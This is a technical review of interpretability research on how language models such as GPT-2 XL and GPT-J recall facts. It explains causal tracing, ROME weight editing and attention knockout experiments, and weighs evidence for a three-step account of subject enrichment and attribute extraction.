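# Factual recall in language models: subject enrichment by early feedforward layers and attribute extraction by attention heads

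## How a language model processes a factual prompt

In factual recall, a language model completes a sentence with a fact that the sentence does not contain. Given the text "Beats Music is owned by", GPT-2 XL continues with "Apple". The prompt doesn't mention Apple, so the answer has to come from the model's weights, the numbers that are learned during training and stay fixed afterwards. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, want to know where in the weights such facts are stored and how they reach the output. Much of their evidence dates from 2022 to 2024 and comes from models that are small by the standards of 2026: GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers), GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) and the Pythia family.

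The Beats Music example comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). Its three-step account of recall is often cited. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. In the Beats Music example, the subject is Beats Music, the relation is ownership, and the object, or attribute, is Apple.

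A model receives the prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 entries. If each word counts as one token, the example has five positions. "Music" ends the subject's name, so position 2 is the last subject position. The model predicts the next token from the last position, "by" at position 5. Geva and colleagues count every token outside the subject, including "by", as expressing the relation. They treat the single token that the model predicts as the attribute, even if it is only a fragment ("Wash" for "Washington"). They keep only prompts that the model completes correctly, so their account describes only successful recall.

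### The residual stream

The model first turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers (1,600 in GPT-2 XL) and then passes these vectors through $L$ layers. Write $\mathbf{x}_i^{\ell}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. Each layer changes it by addition:

$$\mathbf{x}_i^{\ell} = \mathbf{x}_i^{\ell-1} + \underbrace{\mathbf{a}_i^{\ell}}_{\text{attention}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{m}_i^{\ell}}_{\text{feedforward}}$$

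Here $\mathbf{a}_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the layer's attention heads at position $i$ and $\mathbf{m}_i^{\ell}$ is the output of its feedforward layer. (This formula and those below leave out bias terms and layer normalization, a rescaling of the vectors. All vectors are rows.)

The running sum at one position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and every component takes its input from it and adds its output back. Information that one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so an attention head in layer 30 can still read a vector that layer 5 added at "Music". Storage and retrieval could therefore happen many layers apart.

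After the last layer the model compares the vector at the last position, $\mathbf{x}_N^{L}$, with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary:

$$\mathbf{p} = \operatorname{softmax}(\mathbf{x}_N^{L} E^{\top})$$

The matrix $E$ has one row per token, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities $\mathbf{p}$. In the example, for GPT-2 XL to rank "Apple" first, $\mathbf{x}_5^{48}$ must have a larger dot product with the row for "Apple" than with any other row.

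### Attention heads

A layer has $H$ attention heads working in parallel. Head $h$ first computes a weight for each position $c$ from which position $i$ might draw information:

$$A_{ic}^{\ell,h} = \operatorname{softmax}_c\left(\frac{(\mathbf{x}_i^{\ell-1} W_Q^{\ell,h})(\mathbf{x}_c^{\ell-1} W_K^{\ell,h})^{\top}}{\sqrt{d/H}} + M_{ic}\right)$$

The query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ project the two vectors into a smaller space of $d/H$ dimensions, where their dot product measures how well they match. The divisor keeps the scores in a moderate range. The mask $M_{ic}$ is zero when $c$ is at or before $i$ and minus infinity when $c$ comes later, so every later token gets zero weight. The softmax makes the remaining weights sum to one.

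The head then uses these weights to mix information from the positions:

$$\mathbf{a}_i^{\ell,h} = \sum_{c \le i} A_{ic}^{\ell,h}\, \mathbf{x}_c^{\ell-1} W_{VO}^{\ell,h}, \qquad W_{VO}^{\ell,h} = W_V^{\ell,h} W_O^{\ell,h}$$

$W_V$ projects each source vector down to $d/H$ dimensions, and $W_O$ projects the result back up to $d$. The layer's attention output $\mathbf{a}_i^{\ell}$ is the sum over all heads. Elhage and colleagues point out that the query-key weights determine where a head takes information from, while the value-output matrix $W_{VO}$ separately determines what the head does with it. If a head at "by" puts nearly all its weight on "Music", its output at "by" is roughly the vector at "Music" multiplied by $W_{VO}$. Because $W_{VO}$ is learned, the head doesn't have to copy the vector unchanged. It could in principle turn a vector that represents a company into one that represents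 the company's owner, in which case the head's weights would store part of the fact.

Attention is the only component that moves information between positions, so any information about Beats Music that the model uses at "by" must have passed through an attention head in some layer. Attention knockout, which blocks chosen connections between positions, can therefore show in which layers the transfer happens.

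### Feedforward layers as memories

The feedforward layer works on each position separately:

$$\mathbf{m}_i^{\ell} = \sigma\big((\mathbf{x}_i^{\ell-1} + \mathbf{a}_i^{\ell})\, W_I^{\ell}\big)\, W_F^{\ell}$$

$W_I$ expands the vector from $d$ to $d_m$ dimensions, $\sigma$ is a non-linear function that suppresses negative entries, and $W_F$ projects the result back to $d$ dimensions. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that $d_m$ is typically four times $d$, which comes to 6,400 for GPT-2 XL. In GPT-J, the attention heads and the feedforward layer run in parallel, so the feedforward layer's input is $\mathbf{x}_i^{\ell-1}$ alone.

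The same computation can be written as a sum. Let $\mathbf{k}_n$ be the $n$-th column of $W_I$ and $\mathbf{v}_n$ the $n$-th row of $W_F$. Then

$$\mathbf{m}_i^{\ell} = \sum_{n=1}^{d_m} g_n \mathbf{v}_n, \qquad g_n = \sigma\big((\mathbf{x}_i^{\ell-1} + \mathbf{a}_i^{\ell}) \cdot \mathbf{k}_n\big)$$

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) interpret this sum as a memory lookup. Each key $\mathbf{k}_n$ responds to some pattern in the input, and the strength of the response, $g_n$, determines how much of the value $\mathbf{v}_n$ the layer adds to the residual stream. (These keys and values are distinct from those of attention.) For example, a key that responds to the name Beats Music could be paired with a value that encodes "Apple", and the pair would then store the association between the two.

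To test the key-value view of feedforward layers, "Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each key most. Human annotators found at least one pattern for every key. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly superficial, such as text ending in "substitutes", while those in higher layers were more often topics, such as television shows. One key in layer 10 responded to statements that something is part of a group, which is closer to a relation than to a subject. The key-value view alone therefore does not establish at which token position the model looks up a fact.

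A feedforward layer's output usually combines many key-value pairs, so a key doesn't correspond to a single fact. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the 4,096 keys in a layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top-ranked token differed from that of every individual value. Meng and colleagues treat the layer's second matrix as one linear associative memory, rather than as individual pairs, so that it maps a whole pattern of activations to a whole output vector. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives an idealized example in which the first matrix detects that "Michael" and "Jordan" occur together. This triggers a lookup in which the second matrix adds associated information, such as playing basketball, that comes from the weights rather than the input.

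### Reading a vector through the vocabulary

Multiplying a vector from the middle of the network by $E$, the matrix that produces the final prediction, also gives a ranking of tokens. This technique is called vocabulary projection, or the logit lens. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, after noticing that it gives sensible guesses from GPT-2's intermediate layers. When the text so far ended in "an aut", the early guess was "oreceptor", and later layers changed it to the correct "oregressive".

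The residual stream is a sum, so the method also works on its parts. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) applies it to single value vectors. Adding $g_n \mathbf{v}_n$ to the stream multiplies the unnormalized probability of a token $w$ by $\exp(g_n\, \mathbf{v}_n \cdot \mathbf{e}_w)$, where $\mathbf{e}_w$ is the row of $E$ for that token, so each value vector promotes some tokens and demotes others. In the 12-layer GPT-2, annotators could link 37 percent of the top tokens of real value vectors to a recognizable concept, compared with 16 percent for random vectors. Among the value vectors that contribute most at the last subject position of Beats Music in GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues found one in layer 20 whose top tokens include "Apple", "iPod", "cloud" and "software". They picked this example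 by hand and give no rate for such cases, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

The lens is least reliable in the early layers, where the account depends on it most. The 2020 study of keys found that in layers 1 to 10, a value's top token almost never matched the continuation of its key's strongest example. In higher layers, it matched in at most 3.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.0004 percent expected by chance. Early layers may encode information in a different form, so a vector that projects to nonsense may still carry the fact. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the plain logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two other families of open models.

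### What the mask implies

Because of the mask in the attention formula, position 2 can draw only on positions 1 and 2 in every layer. The vectors at "Music" are therefore identical in "Beats Music is owned by" and "Beats Music was founded in", and they cannot depend on a relation that comes later in the sentence.

It therefore makes sense to load many attributes at once. The feedforward layers run at "Music" regardless of what follows, and if they add the owner, the industry and the products to the residual stream, later positions can retrieve whichever one is relevant. The alternative is to keep little more than the name and start the lookup once the relation has appeared, using only the layers that remain.

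The fact that a strategy is sensible does not show that training selected it for that reason. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two reasons a position might hold information that is useful later. Under pre-caching, the model computes the information because it helps predict later tokens. Under the "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, information that helps predict the next token happens to help with later ones too. Models of GPT-2's size showed little pre-caching, and larger ones showed more. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found that pre-cached features in Gemma 2 contributed less to predicting later tokens than features that directly help predict the next token. Both results concern text in general, but they fit the example well enough, because the word right after "Beats Music" is easier to predict if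 the vector at "Music" already marks Beats Music as a streaming service.

The argument from the mask also weakens when the prompt puts the relation first. In "The owner of Beats Music is", the vector at "Music" can take in information from "owner". Subject positions do pick up earlier context of this sort. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) used prompts that tied a fact to a point in time, and found that stopping the subject tokens from attending to the time expression made predictions worse. *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the stages of recall were less clearly separated when the relation came first, although the relation still took effect before the subject.

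### The three-step account and its rival

Geva and colleagues propose that recall happens in three steps. Early feedforward layers enrich the vector at the last subject token, "Music", with many attributes of the subject, including information about Apple. Information about the relation moves from "is owned" to the last position, "by". Attention heads in later layers then use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the enriched subject vector and write it into the residual stream at "by", often using subject-attribute associations stored in the heads' own weights.

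The architecture would also permit a lookup at the last position. Attention could carry the subject's identity to "by" without its attributes. A feedforward layer there, whose input would now encode both Beats Music and ownership, could hold a key for that combination and add "Apple". The output of the attention heads at "by" would then favour no particular answer until a feedforward layer had processed it, whereas on the three-step account it already favours "Apple". A model could also combine the two mechanisms. For instance, feedforward layers at the last position might contribute relation vectors, which promote answers to one relation for many different subjects, while the heads supply the information specific to Beats Music.

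Projecting vectors to the vocabulary cannot alone decide between these. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a chess-playing model, explains that an internal quantity can track a property the model never uses, and that the only way to tell whether the model uses it is to change the quantity and observe the output. For example, "Apple" may be readable at "Music" but have no effect on the prediction at "by". Research on factual recall therefore relies heavily on interventions such as causal tracing, which corrupts the subject and then restores single internal states to see which of them bring the answer back.

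A null result from intervening on one position or one layer is weak evidence that nothing important happens there. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), a probe (a simple classifier trained on internal vectors) identified with 100 percent accuracy which task a model was performing from examples in its prompt. Replacing the vector at any single position never transferred the task, but replacing the vectors at nearly all of the positions together did, which shows that the model used information spread across those positions.

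## Restoring hidden states in GPT-2 XL after the subject is corrupted

Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing to find out which internal vectors of GPT-2 XL carry the information behind a factual prediction.

### Three runs and two effects

The procedure runs the model three times on the same prompt. In the clean run, the researchers leave the prompt unaltered and save every vector $\mathbf{x}_i^{\ell}$. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, and the words that express the relation stay intact. In the third run, they corrupt the subject again but replace the vector at one position and one layer with its clean value. The model then does all later computation as usual.

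Write $P(o)$ for the probability of the correct attribute $o$ in the clean run, $P_*(o)$ for its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,i,\ell}(o)$ for its probability in the run that restores position $i$ at layer $\ell$. The total effect is the damage done by the noise, and the indirect effect is the part of the damage that one restored vector repairs:

$$\mathrm{TE} = P(o) - P_*(o), \qquad \mathrm{IE}_i^{\ell} = P_{*,i,\ell}(o) - P_*(o)$$

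*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), a study mainly of GPT-J, includes the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding noise to the subject lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, a total effect of 0.922. Suppose that restoring a single vector at the end of "Needle" raised the probability to 0.6 (an invented value). The indirect effect of that vector would be 0.6 − 0.001 = 0.599, or about 65 percent of the total effect. If restoring a vector left the probability at 0.001, its indirect effect would be zero.

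The indirect effects of different vectors don't add up to the total effect. The layer 15 vector contains most of what is in the layer 14 vector at the same position, so restoring either one can bring back much of the same information.

### The early site and the late site

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, with ten draws of noise for each. The correct token's probability averaged 27.0 percent in the clean run and 8.47 percent in the corrupted run. They report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

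Restoring a single vector had a strong effect in two places. One was the last position in the final layers, which Meng and colleagues call the late site. This did not surprise them, because the model computes its prediction from the final vector there, so restoring that vector fully recovers the clean prediction. The new finding was an early site at the last subject position in the middle layers. Its average effect peaked at 8.7 percentage points at layer 15 (counting from 0), a little under half of the total effect. The paper's appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0 percent there, which implies an effect of about 6.5 points, so the peak value is best treated as approximate.

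To separate the contributions of feedforward layers and attention, Meng and colleagues restored only the outputs of one or the other. Restoring a single layer's output made almost no difference, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. As the three-step account would predict, feedforward outputs mattered more at the last subject position, with a peak effect of 6.6 points compared with 1.6 points for attention outputs, and attention mattered more at the last position in the prompt. Restoring ten layers of attention output there, around layer 32, raised the probability of the correct answer to 16.5 percent, a gain of about 8 points.

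The effect of restoring a hidden state varied considerably across prompts. When Meng and colleagues chose the most effective layer separately for each prompt, the restored probability at the last subject position averaged 19.5 percent, well above the average for any fixed layer. In some prompts, the last subject token wasn't decisive. The model's prediction for the manufacturer of "Windows Media Player" depended on "Windows", and its prediction for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric" did not depend on "Electric". For Madame de Montesson's place of death, the model relied mostly on the title "Madame", which suggests it was guessing from a stereotype more than recalling a fact about her.

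The early site also appeared in GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although early attention at the last subject position had a more visible effect in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the tracing results on a later model, Gemma-2-2B.

### Noise compared with a different subject

The size of the effect at the early site depends on how the subject is corrupted. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the feedforward experiment in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. They replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, instead of adding noise. The clear peak around layer 16 almost disappeared. Across settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swapped subject.

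Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts more than the information about the subject, because the model was not trained on such inputs. Their evidence is from a different task in GPT-2 small, in which certain attention heads copy one of two names to the output. On clean prompts, these heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. Adding noise changed the weights on the two names to 0.26 and 0.21, whereas swapping the names left the attention pattern intact. Restoring a hidden state may therefore repair this wider disruption as well as supply a missing fact.

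A second possible reason for the higher peak under noise is that noise removes general information about the subject that the swap preserves. The Colosseum is a famous European landmark too, so a vector restored after the swap only has to supply what distinguishes the two buildings. After noise, it can also help by indicating that the subject is a landmark. If so, the higher peak partly reflects this general information, which would still count as enrichment but not as recall of the particular fact.

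Restoring several layers together also inflates the peak. Using the original noise method, Zhang and Nanda compared the joint effect of restoring neighboring feedforward layers with the sum of their separate effects. The joint peak was 1.40 times the summed peak for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring one layer at a time produced only a weak peak at layer 15. The 6.6 points that Meng and colleagues report are thus the joint effect of restoring ten layers and shouldn't be divided among them.

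The measure of success also affects how much the last subject position stands out. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers at that position and divided by the effects at the middle subject tokens. With noise, the ratio was 1.74 when they measured the probability of the answer, as Meng and colleagues did, but 0.77 when they measured the gap between the pre-softmax scores of the correct answer and an alternative. With swapped subjects, the ratios were 4.33 and 1.22, so the last subject position had the smaller effect only when they used noise and measured the score gap.

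Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the noise results are illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks swapping gave the sharper peak. Meng and colleagues had tried other noise distributions and had also corrupted the token after the subject. The early site still appeared each time, with smaller effects. But these checks all used noise, so they can't rule out that noise itself is the problem.

### Freezing the feedforward outputs

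A vector restored at the last subject position can influence the prediction by more than one route. Attention heads at later positions can read it directly, or higher feedforward layers at the same position can transform it first. Meng and colleagues designed a severing test to distinguish these routes.

They first record the feedforward outputs at the last subject position during the corrupted run. They then restore a clean vector at layer $\ell$ as before, but hold the feedforward outputs of all later layers at that position to their recorded values, $\mathbf{m}_{i,*}^{k}$:

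$$\mathbf{x}_i^{k} = \mathbf{x}_i^{k-1} + \mathbf{a}_i^{k} + \mathbf{m}_{i,*}^{k} \qquad \text{for } k > \ell$$

The restored vector can still change the attention outputs $\mathbf{a}_i^{k}$, but not the feedforward outputs. If it loses its effect under this restriction, that effect depended on later feedforward layers.

Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. A clean vector from a low layer identifies the subject, but the rest of the model evidently can't yet produce the answer from it. By the higher layers, the vector no longer needs feedforward processing at the subject. The computation that makes the vector usable must therefore happen in the middle feedforward layers.

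Part of this pattern could be an artifact. More than 40 layers of corrupted output follow a clean vector restored at layer 5, but only a handful follow one restored at layer 40, so severing would do more harm at low layers even if no particular layer were special. Meng and colleagues ran a control in which they froze the attention outputs instead. This control has the same imbalance but produced no similar transition, so the imbalance alone can't explain the result.

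The test gives similar results in other models, at different depths. For GPT-J, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reports a large gap between the intact and severed runs that shrank after layer 8. Meng and colleagues concluded that layers 3 to 8 jointly mediate recall. For Gemma-2-2B, *Circuit-Diff* reports that the difference between severing feedforward layers and severing attention was largest at layers 3 to 10.

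### Why a restored vector need not store the fact

A large indirect effect shows that the rest of the model can use the restored vector to recover some of the answer's lost probability. It doesn't show that the fact is stored at that place. For example, restoring the clean embeddings of all the subject's tokens would bring the answer back completely, because it would undo the corruption. Yet the embeddings may only identify the Space Needle, and later layers may supply "Seattle".

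The same ambiguity applies at layer 15. The restored vector there is the sum of everything that earlier layers have added, including information that attention brought from the subject's other tokens. It might already encode Seattle, or it might encode only the Space Needle, which later components convert into the answer. The severing test narrows the possibilities by showing that middle feedforward layers do some necessary processing of low-layer vectors, but that processing could be looking up attributes or combining "Space" and "Needle" into one recognizable entity.

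The late site fits both accounts of recall equally well. When Meng and colleagues restore attention outputs at the last position, the later feedforward layers there still process the restored information, so the recovery doesn't show whether attention or the feedforward layers produced "Seattle".

Examples from GPT-2 XL illustrate how a tracing peak can depend on the readout. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower and found the peak at layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" and at layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". Both prompts begin with "The Eiffel Tower", so the causal mask guarantees that the clean vectors at the subject are identical. If the peaks lie at the subject, the difference must come from how later positions use those vectors, or from chance in the noise.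 Rewording also moved the peak for the Space Needle from layer 18 to layer 14, but in that case the text before the subject changed too. Benz and colleagues tried only a few prompts and present them as exploratory.

A large indirect effect is evidence of sufficiency, but it doesn't establish that the model would fail without the restored vector. In the corrupted run, that vector may be the only good source of information about the subject, while in normal operation the model may have several.

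### Editing a fact as a test of storage

Because the claim about storage concerns weights, Meng and colleagues tested it by changing weights. Their hypothesis was close to the three-step account, except that attention in higher layers only copies what the middle feedforward layers have added at the subject. They also conjectured that any one of these middle layers could store any fact equally well. If so, changing a subject's entry in a single feedforward layer should be enough to replace a fact about it.

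Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, makes such a change in the layer's second matrix, $W_F$, which it treats as an associative memory. The key $\mathbf{k}_*$ is the average activation inside the feedforward layer at the last subject token, taken over several preceding contexts. The value $\mathbf{v}_*$ is a vector that makes the model produce a chosen false answer when it replaces the layer's output at that token, and an optimization procedure searches for it. ROME then alters the matrix so that the key retrieves the new value:

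$$\hat{W}_F = W_F + \frac{C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*^{\top}\,(\mathbf{v}_* - \mathbf{k}_* W_F)}{\mathbf{k}_* C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*^{\top}}$$

Multiplying both sides by $\mathbf{k}_*$ gives $\mathbf{k}_*\hat{W}_F = \mathbf{v}_*$, as intended. The matrix $C$ summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary Wikipedia text and keeps changes to other entries small.

Meng and colleagues edited feedforward layer 18 of GPT-2 XL to insert false facts from CounterFact, a dataset they built. After the edit, the false answer was more probable than the true one in 100.0 percent of test cases and 96.4 percent of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable in 75.4 percent of cases, down from 78.1 percent before the edit. So editing one feedforward layer can act like changing a fact about one subject, not just like memorizing a sentence.

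Edits worked best on average at the last subject token in the middle layers, and generalization to rewordings peaked at layer 18. When Meng and colleagues instead fine-tuned the attention weights in layer 33, the model repeated the new fact in its original wording but failed to apply it elsewhere. These findings agreed with the tracing results and seemed to confirm that GPT-2 XL stores its facts in the middle layers.

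The confirmation is weaker than it looks, because $\mathbf{v}_*$ is optimized directly to produce the desired output. An edit can therefore succeed at any layer from which a suitable vector can influence the prediction, even if the original fact was not stored there.

### Tracing effects and the best layer to edit

Hase and colleagues noticed that the original comparison averaged over many facts. Tracing and editing could both favor the middle layers on average even if tracing a particular fact did not help identify where to edit it. They therefore compared the two fact by fact, using 652 CounterFact prompts that GPT-J completes correctly.

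For each fact, the tracing effect was the largest effect, at any token, of restoring five adjacent feedforward layers. ROME was then used to insert a false answer at nine different layers, one at a time. The edit's score was the rise in the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. If a fact is easiest to change where tracing locates it, facts with large tracing effects at a layer should also have high edit scores there.

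The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for editing GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits within layers 4 to 9 still changed them.

Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to see how much of the variation in edit scores each factor explained:

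| Predictor of the edit score | Share of variance explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Knowing the tracing effect thus added 0.1 percentage points to what the choice of layer already explained. ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain, and the choice of layer mostly separates the last layer from the rest. Scores on reworded prompts don't have this problem to the same degree, but tracing was still a poor guide to them. The layer explained only 27.9 percent of their variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3 percent.

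The conclusion also held for 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Hase and colleagues isolated these facts to test whether the result arose because most facts are spread over so many layers that every edit hits part of them. They also tested other editing problems, including erasing and strengthening facts, with four editing methods. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points of explained variance. The largest gain came when the edit had to force the correct answer from a noised subject, which closely mimics causal tracing. In GPT-2 XL the largest gain was about two points.

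These results refute the assumption that tracing a fact to a layer identifies the best layer for editing it. They also undermine the inference that a fact was stored at a layer because editing that layer succeeded, since edits succeed at layers where tracing finds little effect. They do not refute the tracing results themselves, and Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with revealing the role of early and middle feedforward layers at the last subject token. They note that ROME works better on average at that token than at others, but that nobody had yet tested this advantage for individual facts.

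Newer evidence suggests the relation between tracing and editing varies by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in layers well beyond those with strong tracing effects. Two other methods of locating the relevant layers agreed with causal tracing in both models, so the mismatch in Dream isn't specific to causal tracing.

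Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers accumulate. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable for storing facts. If they are right, an edit shows where a fact could be stored but doesn't establish where training stored it.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that an intervention can change a model's output by activating a dormant pathway, one that plays no part in the model's normal computation. They connect this effect to rank-one edits of facts. An edited model might then give the new answer without using the mechanism that produced the old one.

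An example from Benz and colleagues is consistent with that. When GPT-2 XL completes "Elon Musk was born in", a token related to South Africa first appears in the top ten of the vocabulary projection at layer 39, and "South" reaches first place at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 that changes the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" already ranks first at layer 24. If the edit had simply replaced one stored birthplace with another, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one.

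## Blocking attention from the last position

Causal tracing shows which internal vectors can restore an answer, but not how the information in them reaches the position where the model makes its prediction. Only attention moves information between positions, so Geva and colleagues blocked selected attention connections and measured how much the prediction worsened. They call this method attention knockout.

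### Closing a connection

In the Beats Music example, "by" is the last position ($N = 5$). To stop it from reading the subject in layer $\ell'$, Geva and colleagues set the mask entries for positions 1 and 2 to minus infinity in all of the layer's heads:

$$M_{Nc}^{\ell',h} = -\infty \qquad \text{for every blocked position } c \text{ and every head } h$$

The softmax then gives these positions zero weight, just as it does for tokens that come later in the text. The block covers a window of consecutive layers around a chosen layer $\ell$: nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, a little under a fifth of each model's depth. Attention outside the window works as usual. The outcome is the relative change in the probability of the answer $o$:

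$$\Delta = \frac{P_{\text{blocked}}(o) - P(o)}{P(o)}$$

If blocking attention lowered the probability of "Apple" from 0.5 to 0.2 (invented values), the relative change would be −60 percent. Sliding the window through the network gives a curve showing in which layers the connection matters. Meng and colleagues report their tracing effects in percentage points, so the two sets of effect sizes aren't comparable.

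A knockout does more than remove information, because the remaining attention weights still have to sum to one, as *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out. Suppose a head at "by" gives three positions the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Blocking the first position leaves 0.3 and 0.1, which the softmax rescales to 0.75 and 0.25. The head now draws 2.5 times as much from each of the other positions as it did before. For a set $B$ of blocked positions, the new weights are

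$$A'_{Nc} = \frac{A_{Nc}}{1 - \sum_{b \in B} A_{Nb}} \qquad \text{for } c \notin B$$

This is exact only in the first layer of the window. In later layers, the altered vector at "by" also changes the queries, so the heads compute different weights even before the block is applied.

Knockout tests whether the prediction depends on attention from "by" to certain positions in certain layers, whereas causal tracing corrupts the subject and tests whether restoring one vector is enough to bring the answer back. Knockout leaves the subject intact, and because no position comes after "by", blocking its attention can make only the vector at "by" unnatural. The vectors at all other positions stay exactly as they were in the ordinary run, so the doubts that Zhang and Nanda raised about noise don't apply to the vector at "Music".

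### Two drops at different depths

Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on 1,209 CounterFact prompts and GPT-J on 1,199, using only prompts that the model completes correctly. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject positions in the middle-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other positions before the last one lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, and did so in earlier layers.

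*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) adapted the method to Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, state-space models that process text without standard attention. Stopping the final token from receiving information from the subject in late-intermediate layers again caused a notable drop.

The subject often comes first in the prompt, so word order could have produced the pattern. To test this, Geva and colleagues split the prompts into those that begin with the subject and those in which it comes later. Subject information reached the last position in the same range of layers in both groups. Results for the other positions were less consistent. When the relation came before the subject, blocking attention to the other positions hurt the prediction more, and the effect was spread over all the layers.

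Geva and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that, in GPT-like models, stopping the last position from attending to the first typically hurts the prediction, whatever token is there. Part of the reason may be that the remaining attention weights are renormalized. If a head puts 0.9 of its weight on the first position, blocking that position multiplies the head's other weights by ten.

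They repeated the experiment with the first position left open. Both drops remained, still in different layers, but the largest effect of blocking the subject shrank from 60 to 40 percent. In GPT-J, blocking the non-subject positions had lowered the probability by about 20 percent throughout layers 5 to 20, and now lowered it by less than 5 percent. So 40 percent is probably the better estimate of what the subject tokens contribute, and much of the apparent reliance on the relation in GPT-J's middle layers came from blocking the first position.

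Geva and colleagues also tested which subject token matters by blocking all the subject positions except one in GPT-2 XL. The prediction usually survived if the last subject position was left open, but its probability typically fell by 50 to 100 percent if the open position was any other. This supports focusing on "Music" rather than "Beats". The result is a little hard to reconcile with the first-position effect, though, because when a prompt begins with a subject of several tokens, leaving only the last one open also blocks position 1.

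The two drops appeared in the same order with windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers, and wider windows made them deeper. The exception was GPT-2 XL with a one-layer window, where blocking the non-subject positions caused no significant change. Evidently, several layers can pass on the information from those positions, so blocking only one has little effect.

### What the order supports

Geva and colleagues conclude that the relation reaches the last position before the subject's information does. The order can be inferred from where the probability drops, because each block covers only one window of layers and the last position can still read in the others. When attention to "owned" is blocked in the early layers, later layers can still attend to it. The probability falls anyway, so these later reads come too late or don't happen. When attention to "Music" is blocked in the middle-upper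 layers, "by" has already had many layers in which to read it. The probability falls here too, so the earlier reads can't have supplied everything the prediction needs.

This timing fits the three-step account. A head computes its query from the vector at "by", so if that vector already represents ownership when the head attends to "Music", the head can use it to select the owner. The timing also counts against a simple version of the rival account, in which attention only has to carry the subject's identity to "by". The name is available at the subject from the first layers on, so there is no obvious reason for this transfer to happen late. However, the model may first have to combine "Beats" and "Music" into one entity, and feedforward layers at "by" could still look up the answer after a late transfer. Knockout shows when important information reaches the last position, but not whether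 that information is "Apple".

Blocking attention also does not show that the information arriving early is the relation. The tokens "is" and "owned" carry other information too, about grammar and what kind of word comes next. There is separate evidence that the early information includes the relation. In a review of earlier research, *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers can isolate relation information from subject information at the final token and transplant it into other prompts.

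Geva and colleagues also checked the order without blocking anything. They computed how sensitive the answer's score is to small changes in each vector and multiplied this gradient by the vector to estimate roughly how much each position contributes at each layer. On average, the subject tokens stayed relevant until about two thirds of the way through the network, whereas the relation tokens mattered mainly in the first few layers. This method relies on a linear approximation, but renormalization can't affect it, and its results agree with those of the knockout experiment.

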